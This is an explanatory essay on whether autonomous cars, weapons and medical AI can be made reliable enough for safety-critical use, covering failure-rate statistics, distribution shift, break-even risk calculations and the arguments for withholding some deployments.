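# Whether autonomous vehicles, weapons and medical systems can be reliable enough, and when to withhold them

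## What reliability, safety and autonomy mean

Autonomous vehicles, weapons and medical systems use artificial intelligence to drive, attack targets, or diagnose and treat patients without a person approving every step. Their mistakes can kill people, and engineers call such systems safety-critical. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) applies the term to systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Aeroplanes, nuclear reactors and defibrillators have long been in this category. Autonomous systems differ from them in that their software learns its behaviour from examples (machine learning) instead of following rules written by a programmer.

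Researchers disagree about whether such software can become reliable enough for the most dangerous jobs. Some think it may never be reliable enough for certain uses, and that nobody should deploy it for those. Others answer that the people who now do these jobs also fail often. Much of the disagreement depends on what researchers count as a failure and how they count failures.

### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure for a stated time, distance or number of uses, under stated conditions. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) identifies failure, time and environment as the three elements of the definition. A reliability figure means very little unless it specifies all three.

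Reliability can be measured over units other than clock time. Hong and colleagues suggest miles for a car and the number of calls for an algorithm. The choice of unit changes how reliable a system looks, and someone selling it would presumably choose the most flattering one. For example, a hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis might have one injury crash per million miles, an average speed of 20 miles per hour and an average ride of five miles. That is one crash per 50,000 hours of driving, or one per 200,000 rides. If the software in each car classifies ten camera images a second, it is also one crash per 1.8 billion images.

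All of those are failure rates, meaning expected failures per mile, hour or use. Converting a rate per mile into a reliability requires specifying a distance. If the rate λ stays constant, the probability of driving m miles without a failure is e^(−λm). One of the invented taxis, covering 50,000 miles a year, has about a 95% chance of a year without an injury crash. A thousand of them would average 50 such crashes a year, with almost no chance of a year without one. A passenger and a city regulator can therefore reasonably feel differently about the same rate.

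The kind of failure matters just as much. Hong and colleagues count a "disengagement" of a self-driving test car, when the automated driving stops and the human driver takes over, as a failure. Most disengagements hurt nobody, so a car's disengagement rate and its death rate measure quite different things. The human benchmark, which is the failure rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions, needs the same care. Test results do too, because a test never reveals the true failure rate. It supports a confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence.

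Engineers use the term operational design domain for the conditions (places, weather, patients, targets) in which they intend a system to work. Hong and colleagues point out that the training data for learned software also set a boundary. An object that never appeared in the data is outside the intended environment, even if it is on the road in front of the vehicle.

### Safety

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The National Academies committee treats risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on how the system is used and changes over time. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any passenger would today.

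A system can be unreliable and fairly safe. Picture a car that keeps stopping for no reason, at shadows or drifting plastic bags. It fails at its task several times a day, but if it stops gently on quiet streets it injures no one. (On a motorway the same habit could kill, and an aeroplane cannot stop at all, so this sort of safety depends on there being a harmless way to fail.)

A weapon whose software mistakes every large tracked vehicle for an enemy tank could be highly reliable but unsafe. It would hit bulldozers nearly every time, in any weather, without any component failing, and making it more reliable would kill more people. The safety standard ISO 21448 addresses a related problem. It covers harm that occurs when a system works as intended but meets situations it can't handle, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

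A catastrophic failure is one that causes very large or irreversible harm, such as deaths or the start of a war.

### How machines fail, and how learned software fails

Some faults occur at random, as when a sensor ages, a chip overheats or an electrical disturbance flips a bit in memory. These faults appear in different copies of a machine at different times, and engineers have mature methods for measuring how often. A design fault is a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and every copy has it from the first day.

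The classic defence against random faults is redundancy, a second independent means of doing the same job. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft carries two. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, the chance rises to about one in ten million, a thousand times higher. When one fault makes several components, or every copy of a system, fail together, it is called a common-cause failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, counts a set of failures as a single failure if an applicant cannot show that they are independent.

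Running the same program on two computers protects an aircraft if one computer breaks, but not if the program contains a mistake. The problem grows across a whole fleet. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, relays a military version of the worry, that a flaw that makes one battlefield robot attack the wrong targets could be present in every robot in the force. Unlike a tired soldier, whose mistake is his own, identical robots would all make the same mistake.

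Most of the concern about AI reliability is about software. Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, and judged that 72 involved reliability. Of those 72, 29 involved deaths or injuries. These counts cover only incidents that made the news, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without the total number of miles driven or uses. Typical causes included prediction errors, poor data and deliberate attacks. Many of the prediction errors occurred because the training environment differed from the real one.

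A fixed program usually gives the same answer to the same input, so its probability of failure depends on how often it receives inputs it gets wrong. Its failure rate can therefore change when its surroundings change, even if the code stays the same. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 in clear conditions and one in ten in fog at night. If 1% of its encounters happen on foggy nights, it misses about one pedestrian in 500 overall. In a city where 10% of them do, it misses about one in 90.

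Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. The National Academies committee traces it to three sources. The training data may cover part of the operational design domain thinly. Developers may have trained the system on simulations, which they often need for rare and dangerous scenes but which differ from the real world. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a veterans' hospital adopts an imaging program trained on a university hospital's patients. A change of equipment can also cause a shift. Programs trained on scans from particular MRI machines lose accuracy on scans from other machines.

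Learned software is prone to this because training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numbers to reduce the total error on a set of examples. Rare cases add little to that total, so training tends to sacrifice accuracy on them to improve accuracy on common ones. It can also produce a program that relies on the wrong clue. The committee describes a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. In conventional software, a reviewer could compare the code with a written specification and perhaps find the fault. In learned software, the examples serve as the specification, and nobody can yet find what they leave out by inspecting the network's numbers.

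### Average case, worst case and the unknown

The invented pedestrian detector is right 99.8% of the time on average, but 90% of the time in fog at night. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar where Dietterich, who sat on the National Academies committee, said that machine learning researchers have mostly looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a person might get hit. George Pappas, the committee's chair, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, whereas machine learning researchers want one model that works everywhere.

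The committee finds that today's learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical equipment, and it blames statistical assumptions that give rare events too little weight. It wants verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. It illustrates the gap by comparing 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with a common requirement of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the ImageNet figure counts errors per photograph and the committee gives no unit for the other. A car also captures many successive images of the same pedestrian, and may have radar as well. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 network, though a better average would not remove the difficulty with rare cases. The committee concludes that the learned components cannot reach the required rate alone, so designers will have to reach it for the whole system,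 using extra sensors, fault detection and other safeguards.

Some rare cases are foreseeable. Dietterich's 2017 address separates known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, the aspects that its models do not capture. Whether a child behind a parked van will run out is a known unknown, so the car can assign it a probability and slow down. A kind of vehicle that the car's designers never imagined is an unknown unknown, and the software cannot assign it a probability. Dietterich gives two reasons why engineers cannot model everything. First, nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on (his example is that a car will start only if there is no potato in the tail pipe). Second, more complex models need more training data to reach the same error rate, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount of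 data.

A system can check for unfamiliar inputs and act cautiously when it detects one, but this detection is fallible. Neural networks learn mainly the features that their training task required, so they may fail to detect a new object that differs in other ways.

### Autonomy

An autonomous system carries out decisions or actions without a person approving each one. Automation in cars is usually described using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (driving anywhere, in all conditions, without human input). The National Academies committee summarises the middle levels, which matter most here, as follows. At Level 2, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays engaged and ready to take over. At Level 3, the car handles all of the driving in certain conditions, and the driver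 may attend to something else but has to respond when the car asks. At Level 4, the car needs no human inside its operational design domain.

Surgery has similar scales of autonomy. Many surgical robots are remote-controlled instruments that steady and shrink the surgeon's hand movements, so they have no autonomy in the sense used here. Engineers are now automating particular steps, such as suturing, and usually rely on expert supervision for safety. The simplest way to gauge the autonomy of diagnostic programs and weapons is to ask what the person does.

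| System | A person approves each action | A person supervises | No person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Proposes a lane change and waits for the driver | Level 2: steers and brakes while the driver watches | Level 4: drives alone within its domain |
| Diagnostic program | Marks suspicious areas; a doctor makes the diagnosis | Issues results that a doctor monitors and can overrule | Issues results that no doctor checks |
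| Surgical robot | Plans a stitch and waits for the surgeon | Stitches while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it | Completes the step with no surgeon watching |
| Weapon | Proposes a target; an operator authorises the attack | Attacks unless an operator stops it | Selects and attacks targets with no operator involved |

The definition above counts everything to the right of the approval column as autonomous. Carmakers and regulators often use the word more narrowly, and the committee reserves "fully autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5. Level 3 fits partly in each of the last two columns, because the driver doesn't have to supervise until the car signals him to take over.

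The arrangements between machine and people that the columns describe can be weaker than they look. An operator with two seconds to veto a strike provides little real supervision. A doctor who approves every result may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned. It therefore often makes sense to assess the machine and the people who supervise it, correct it or act on its output as one unit, called the joint human-AI system.

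### Two reference rates

On American roads in 2025, an estimated 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles, or one for every 91 million miles, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The estimated total was 36,640 deaths, and the rate was down from 1.19 in 2024. The latest official figure, from NHTSA's press release *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 10, 2026), is 1.02 for January to June 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the full year (it was 1.05 in the first half of 2025), so 1.10 is the safer figure to use.

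The count includes pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in vehicles, provided they die within 30 days of the crash. Death rates vary widely between states. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59, which is a good reason to insist on "the same conditions" in any human benchmark.

In civil aviation, the FAA defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. The limit is about one in ten million per flight hour for less severe conditions that could kill or seriously injure a few people. The FAA intends these numbers to supplement engineering judgement. In many industries, such numbers would form part of a safety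 case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the International Federation of Airworthiness's stated objective of less than one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the allowance among them gives one per billion hours for each.

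Comparisons between cars and aircraft depend on which aviation target is used. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about one per three million hours of driving. That is about 330 times the aviation target for a single failure condition, but only about three times the objective for the whole aircraft. Even the smaller ratio compares deaths with accidents, and one air accident can kill hundreds of people. The road figure also includes deaths from drunk driving and speeding, whereas the aviation objective covers only failures of the aircraft's own systems.

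## The argument that some uses should not be deployed

Engineers have already made some dangerous technology extremely reliable. As the National Academies committee points out, the 2022 figures for commercial jets imply that someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Researchers who want to withhold certain uses of AI doubt that learned software can match this sort of record where it would need to. Their argument has four premises:

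1. In some uses, a failure can be catastrophic.
2. The failure rate that society can tolerate in those uses is therefore very low.
3. The system, together with the people who run it, cannot reach that rate, or nobody can show that it does.
4. Developers and governments should withhold any use that fails this test.

The argument applies to each use separately, so the same program may be acceptable in one job but not in another. It also involves both a question of fact, how often the system fails, which may have no known answer, and questions of value. Engineers have no special authority to decide those questions, which include how much risk to tolerate and who has to prove what before deployment.

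### How the argument developed

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) made an early version of this argument in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, partly in response to public alarm about superintelligent machines. They thought ordinary mistakes were the nearer danger, and were concerned about the growing complexity of AI systems and their use in controlling cars, surgical robots and weapons (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2017). They concluded that nobody should put AI in control of a potentially dangerous system without a high degree of assurance that it will behave safely.

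That October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) returned to the subject in milder terms in *Rise of Concerns about AI*. They dropped the general prohibition but kept one firm condition, that AI should not control high-stakes decisions until people are confident it can survive large-scale cyberattacks. They also explained why a human backup may not make up for a machine's faults. A pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not understand what the aircraft is doing, and this has led to accidents. In an accompanying video, Dietterich illustrated the difference in stakes by comparing a voice assistant that gives the wrong start time for a film with a surgical robot that kills its patient.

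Dietterich's first remedy was safer design. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reports him calling for systems that stay safe when their AI components make errors. In his 2017 address, Dietterich judged AI not yet robust enough for any of the high-stakes uses he listed, including cars and surgery, but he called for withholding only autonomous weapons. He opposed putting them on the battlefield without strong guarantees for the robots and their human operators together, and thought a treaty banning them would be safer.

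Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, made the fullest version of this argument: nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding human organisation cannot achieve high reliability. He argued that powerful technology magnifies human faults, just as an angry man with a machine gun can kill far more people than one with his fists. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that sufficiently complex systems cannot avoid catastrophic accidents, but later researchers studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Dietterich drew his rule from this later research.

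Dietterich's example is face recognition by the police. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales force caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. He calls this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, but that is the share of alerts that were wrong. The share of innocent passers-by who set off an alert would be far smaller. Wanted people are rare in a crowd, so even a good program produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a million people walk past a camera and 100 of them are wanted. A program that recognises 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others gives about 1,000 false alerts, or 92% of the total.

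Dietterich thought the South Wales police could manage this by having staff check every alert, look for patterns in the errors and keep the list of warrants accurate. His revised version of the essay, *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), adds fallback methods to compensate for the software's known weakness on dark skin. He then considered a proposal to build the same technology into officers' body cameras. An officer alone and facing someone believed to be armed has no time to check anything, and Dietterich found it hard to imagine any organisation that could make the technology safe in a gunfight.

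The example shows well why the test has to include people, since the software could be identical in both cases, but it is less complete as an argument for refusal. Dietterich gives no failure rate that would count as high reliability, and he admits that he does not know the South Wales procedures in detail. A police force could also send matches to a control room, or run the software only on recorded video, so his objection would apply to live alerts and not to the cameras. Better software would help even the lone officer, who would have fewer false alarms to check.

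### The break-even probability

A simple calculation gives some idea of how low "very low" has to be. Let B be the benefit of one use, C the cost of a catastrophe, and p the probability that a use causes one. On average each use gains B and loses p × C, so it is worthwhile only if p is below B/C, the break-even probability. (If the catastrophe also wipes out the benefit, the exact figure is B/(B + C), which is almost the same when C is much larger than B.)

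Suppose a ride in a driverless taxi is worth $10 more than it costs to provide, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million. These figures are invented to illustrate how the limit changes.

| Harm from one catastrophe | C | Break-even probability per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | $10 million | 1 in a million |
| 10 deaths | $100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 deaths | $10 billion | 1 in a billion |

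A fault shared by a whole fleet of autonomous taxis could kill 1,000 people, far more than any ordinary crash. For example, one car could upload a corrupted map to all the others, causing 1,000 taxis to run red lights on the same morning and kill one person each. This common-cause failure would kill 1,000 times as many people as a crash with one death, so the acceptable probability of any one ride triggering it is 1,000 times lower.

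A shared fault that kills 1,000 people at once in every billion rides causes the same average number of deaths as separate faults that kill one person in every million. The shared fault is still worse, because a company can take its cars off the road after the first few separate crashes, whereas a simultaneous failure does its damage before anyone can react. Harm may also grow faster than the number of failures. For example, 1,000 armed robots firing across a border might start a war, where one might cause a diplomatic incident.

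*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes a mild shared failure in San Francisco in December 2025. A power cut put traffic signals out of action, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis froze in the street with their hazard lights on. So many needed help at once that they apparently overwhelmed the company's remote staff, and Waymo halted operations for the day. Stopping is a fairly gentle way for a car to fail, but the cars all depended on the same remote staff, so a problem that affected many of them at once could also leave them without human help.

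The least reliable number in the calculation is usually C, the harm from a failure. EFF, an American digital rights group, thinks the greatest risk of military AI comes from interactions between deployed systems, which it considers impossible to model. If that is right, nobody can sensibly estimate C for a weapon by studying the weapon alone. A large enough C also makes the formula absurd, because the acceptable failure rate becomes so close to zero that people could not be allowed to do the job either. *Assured autonomy* (2025) discusses uses where the acceptable failure rate is "effectively zero", and argues that plausible output from a language model cannot replace assurance there. No machine or person has ever achieved a failure rate of literally zero.

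### Unreachable, unprovable or too expensive

Critics who call a system too unreliable may mean that it cannot be made reliable enough, that it might be reliable enough but nobody can prove it, or that the proof and the safeguards would cost more than the use is worth. People often confuse these claims, although evidence against one may not refute the others.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), the engineering professor Mary Cummings argues that the rate is unreachable. She distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensory input, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and experience to fill the gaps. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible part and infers the rest. In her view, machine learning does only bottom-up reasoning, so it handles routine driving but fails as uncertainty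 grows. She does not think combining it with hand-written rules would fix this.

One of her examples is a collision in Las Vegas, where a lorry driver slowly backed up towards a driverless shuttle and expected it to make room, as a human driver would. The shuttle could not reverse, so better reasoning might not have helped much. She concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. Some of her evidence is out of date. Today's models can infer what a half-hidden road sign means, so it is hard to argue that machine learning can never do such things, but that does not show that they do them dependably enough.

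In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) wants a moratorium on using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to control or guide any weapon. It would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as true. According to Carchidi, she objects that the outputs are too often wrong and that the same input may produce different outputs. She also says that generative AI went through no military research and development, while drones went through 30 years of it.

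Her paper combines two of the claims. She calls generative AI inherently unreliable, which suggests that it cannot achieve the required rate, but her condition for lifting the ban concerns prediction. A model could hallucinate at a perfectly predictable rate and still do so far too often to control a missile. Conversely, a system might almost never fail without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

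The lack of proof matters most when C is large, because a small doubt can then outweigh everything else. Suppose engineers calculate that a weapon has a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a catastrophe per use, but think there is a 10% chance that their analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100,000. The overall probability is then about one in a million, which is 1,000 times too high if the limit is one in a billion. To meet the limit, they would have to reduce the chance of a mistaken analysis to less than about one in 10,000. Few safety arguments deserve that much confidence, and ordinary testing also has limits at such low rates.

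Some researchers think mathematics can supply the missing proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with quantitative safety guarantees. These guarantees require a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The guarantees depend on the accuracy of the model, so Dietterich's argument that engineers cannot model everything also applies to them.

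In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) is more hopeful than his earlier rule might suggest. He warns that learning theory gives no guarantee under distribution shift, when errors can be arbitrarily serious. But he thinks engineers could fit machine learning into their normal safety process if they deliberately collected data for every scenario and checked how a network behaves between its training examples. He concedes that the methods for this check may not work on large networks.

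The argument that safeguards would be too expensive is less dramatic but may decide more cases. A taxi company could assign a trained supervisor to every driverless car, but it would then save nothing on drivers. A police force could staff a control room to check every body-camera alert, but it might catch more criminals by spending the money elsewhere. People can reject a system on these grounds without taking a view on what AI can or cannot do, and the objection no longer applies if sensors, testing or supervision become cheap enough.

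### Objections

One objection is that human drivers, surgeons and soldiers also make fatal mistakes, so a fair test would compare the machine with them rather than with perfection. If people doing the same job cause the same catastrophe with probability h, replacing them is worthwhile when p is below h + B/C, where B is now the extra benefit of using the machine instead of a person.

At the 2025 American death rate, a five-mile ride with a human driver has about a one in 18 million chance of causing a death. The one-in-a-million limit in the table would allow a taxi 18 times as deadly, because it compares the ride with no ride. If a human-driven taxi is available and the driverless one is only $1 cheaper, the limit is about one in 6.5 million. That still allows nearly three times as many deaths as a human driver causes, and pedestrians would have good reason to object, since they share the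 risk but don't get the discount. Beyond the break-even probability, a use is no longer worthwhile on average, but a city may reasonably demand a much lower risk than that. Dietterich's 2025 talk gives one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. At 60 miles per hour, that is one death in six billion miles, about 66 times rarer than on American roads today.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that machine learning can match people on average and still fail in ways that seem senseless to a human. This makes its errors harder for a supervisor to anticipate. Human mistakes are also mostly independent. People share some faults, as when every doctor follows the same mistaken guideline, but 1,000 taxi drivers will not all run a red light at the same moment. For that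 kind of catastrophe, h is close to zero, so the fact that people also fail does little to raise the limit.

Withholding a system can also lead to deaths. Dietterich and Horvitz thought in 2015 that existing technology could save many thousands of people from road accidents and medical errors. Deaths that a system would have prevented belong in B, and including them can change the answer. Suppose a diagnostic program saves one patient in 100,000. At $10 million per life, that is worth $100 per patient, ten times the value of the taxi ride, so the limit is ten times higher. A shared fault that could kill 1,000 patients would still have to be rarer than one in 100 million uses. The program might meet that limit if the hospital can catch such a fault early, and the deaths it would prevent are then a strong reason to deploy it without waiting.

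Weapons are a harder case because people dispute the benefit. Dietterich's 2017 address mentions advocates who expect battlefield robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers, since robots do not suffer from stress or anger. If the advocates are right, withholding the robots would mean more civilian deaths. But that benefit depends on the robots identifying targets correctly, and their ability to do so is in doubt.

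The most practical objection is that engineers can narrow the operational design domain until the system is reliable enough. Cummings accepts this in part, allowing that slow driverless shuttles in protected environments may be worth having despite their flaws, and that demanding perfection could lose real benefits. On this view, a system that fails a test should often be limited to a smaller use, such as a fixed route at 15 miles per hour, and banned outright only as a last resort.

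Restricting a system to narrow conditions works only if those conditions hold. The National Academies committee describes racing drones, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed them when the organisers changed the track slightly. A shuttle operator can choose the route and close it in bad weather, and a hospital can control much of what happens in an operating theatre. An army cannot control a battlefield like this, because the enemy has every reason to create conditions that the weapon's designers did not foresee. Because novelty detection is fallible, the weapon may also fail to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. The objection is therefore much stronger for cars and medicine than for weapons.

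Finally, AI is improving so quickly that any list of forbidden uses may soon be out of date. The National Academies committee describes its findings as a snapshot of the end of 2024. Rapid progress is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot reach the required rate, and there is considerable risk in saying that AI will never acquire a particular skill. Progress is weaker evidence against the claim that nobody can prove a system has reached that rate. Carchidi argues that benchmark scores have risen without a matching rise in real-world reliability or in guarantees of performance.

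Most versions of the argument already allow for progress, since Dietterich and Cummings both ask for refusal only until certain conditions are met. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject any time limit on refusal, but they oppose AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which does not describe a taxi that drives wherever the passenger asks. A temporary refusal is only as good as the arrangements for reviewing it, and fast progress makes the review both more urgent and harder. A developer who replaces a model every few months may have to gather much of the evidence again, because test results for one version do not automatically hold for the next.

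## How much testing would show a very low failure rate

The simplest way to show that a system rarely fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Even a fairly unreliable system will probably get through a short test without failing, so engineers need to know how long a system must run without failing before the test is good evidence of a low failure rate.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails in one trial, which could be a use, a mile or an hour. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the system passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np).

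The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which n uses without a failure would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives np = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 uses without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives tables for both confidence levels, intended for engineers who assess critical software.

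If a company submitted 100 systems that each fail on average once in 1,000 uses, about five would get through 3,000 uses without failing, by luck. The chance that a system that passes is good therefore also depends on how many good ones the company submitted, and is not necessarily 95%.

Even a system ten times as reliable as the claim requires has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test. A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.7, so the tester would then need about 4,700 uses in total.

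For a machine that runs continuously, n is a number of hours.

| Failure rate to show, with 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

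The last row shows the aviation target for a single catastrophic failure condition. No manufacturer can test a new aircraft for 342 years, let alone 342,000.

### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for a way around these numbers and found none. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy of the software would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

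One way to save time is to use data from debugging. Testers usually fix each fault they find, so the intervals between failures tend to lengthen. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these intervals and extrapolates it to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

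Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a military-style command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure by its 40th failure, and 70 times by its 130th. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year, and fixing any one of them would make almost no difference to that rate.

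Engineers have also tried to apply redundancy to software. Separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism picks the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours, even though each version fails often enough for a tester to measure its failure rate. But if the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

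In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separate versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The average version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The result ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers later confirmed it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, adds that the experiments did find some benefit from using several versions. It is hard to know how much a particular system benefits.

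Versions fail together partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood gives a subtler reason, that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and any two fail together on one in 10,000, even though neither team copied the other's mistakes. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, when they would fail together on one in a million. The same presumably applies to two neural networks that are both worse at detecting pedestrians in fog.

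Butler and Finelli show that testing the versions together can't establish that they fail independently enough for an aircraft, though it can reveal that they don't. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions should fail together about once in several billion hours. But suppose the true rate of joint failure is one in ten million hours, which is hundreds of times higher. A test lasting 100 years would most likely not show a single joint failure.

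### What testing can show

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treat the failure rate as uncertain and update the probability of each possible rate as results arrive. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. That observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system even odds of surviving another billion.

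A company's good record with earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If its methods have produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer had no opinion about those methods beforehand, the probability that the next system also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts would be an excellent record for most businesses, but they give a probability of 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system misses its safety target by an unknown amount.

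Testing can demonstrate more modest targets. Littlewood's example is the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, if something goes wrong. This software acts only when it is needed, so its reliability is measured as the probability of failure per demand. Showing with 99% confidence that this probability is at most one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing that it is at most one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. The original requirement was one in 10,000, but experts judged that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. Engineers reassessed the safety of the whole plant and found that acceptable. They ran extensive statistical tests after the station had its licence.

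The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Software may be this reliable even when nobody can prove it beforehand. Littlewood notes that the service records of some civil aircraft have borne out the claims their makers made before the aircraft flew, though equally competent engineers got the Ariane 5 rocket wrong. It is hard to tell in advance which systems will be that reliable.

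The lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers often credit them with one.

### Miles for a driverless car

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Their benchmark for human drivers was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

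That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over five billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. Chance often moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is just enough to be statistically significant at the 95% level. A test of that length would detect the improvement only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

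| What the test should show | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting reported injuries | Miles, counting reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

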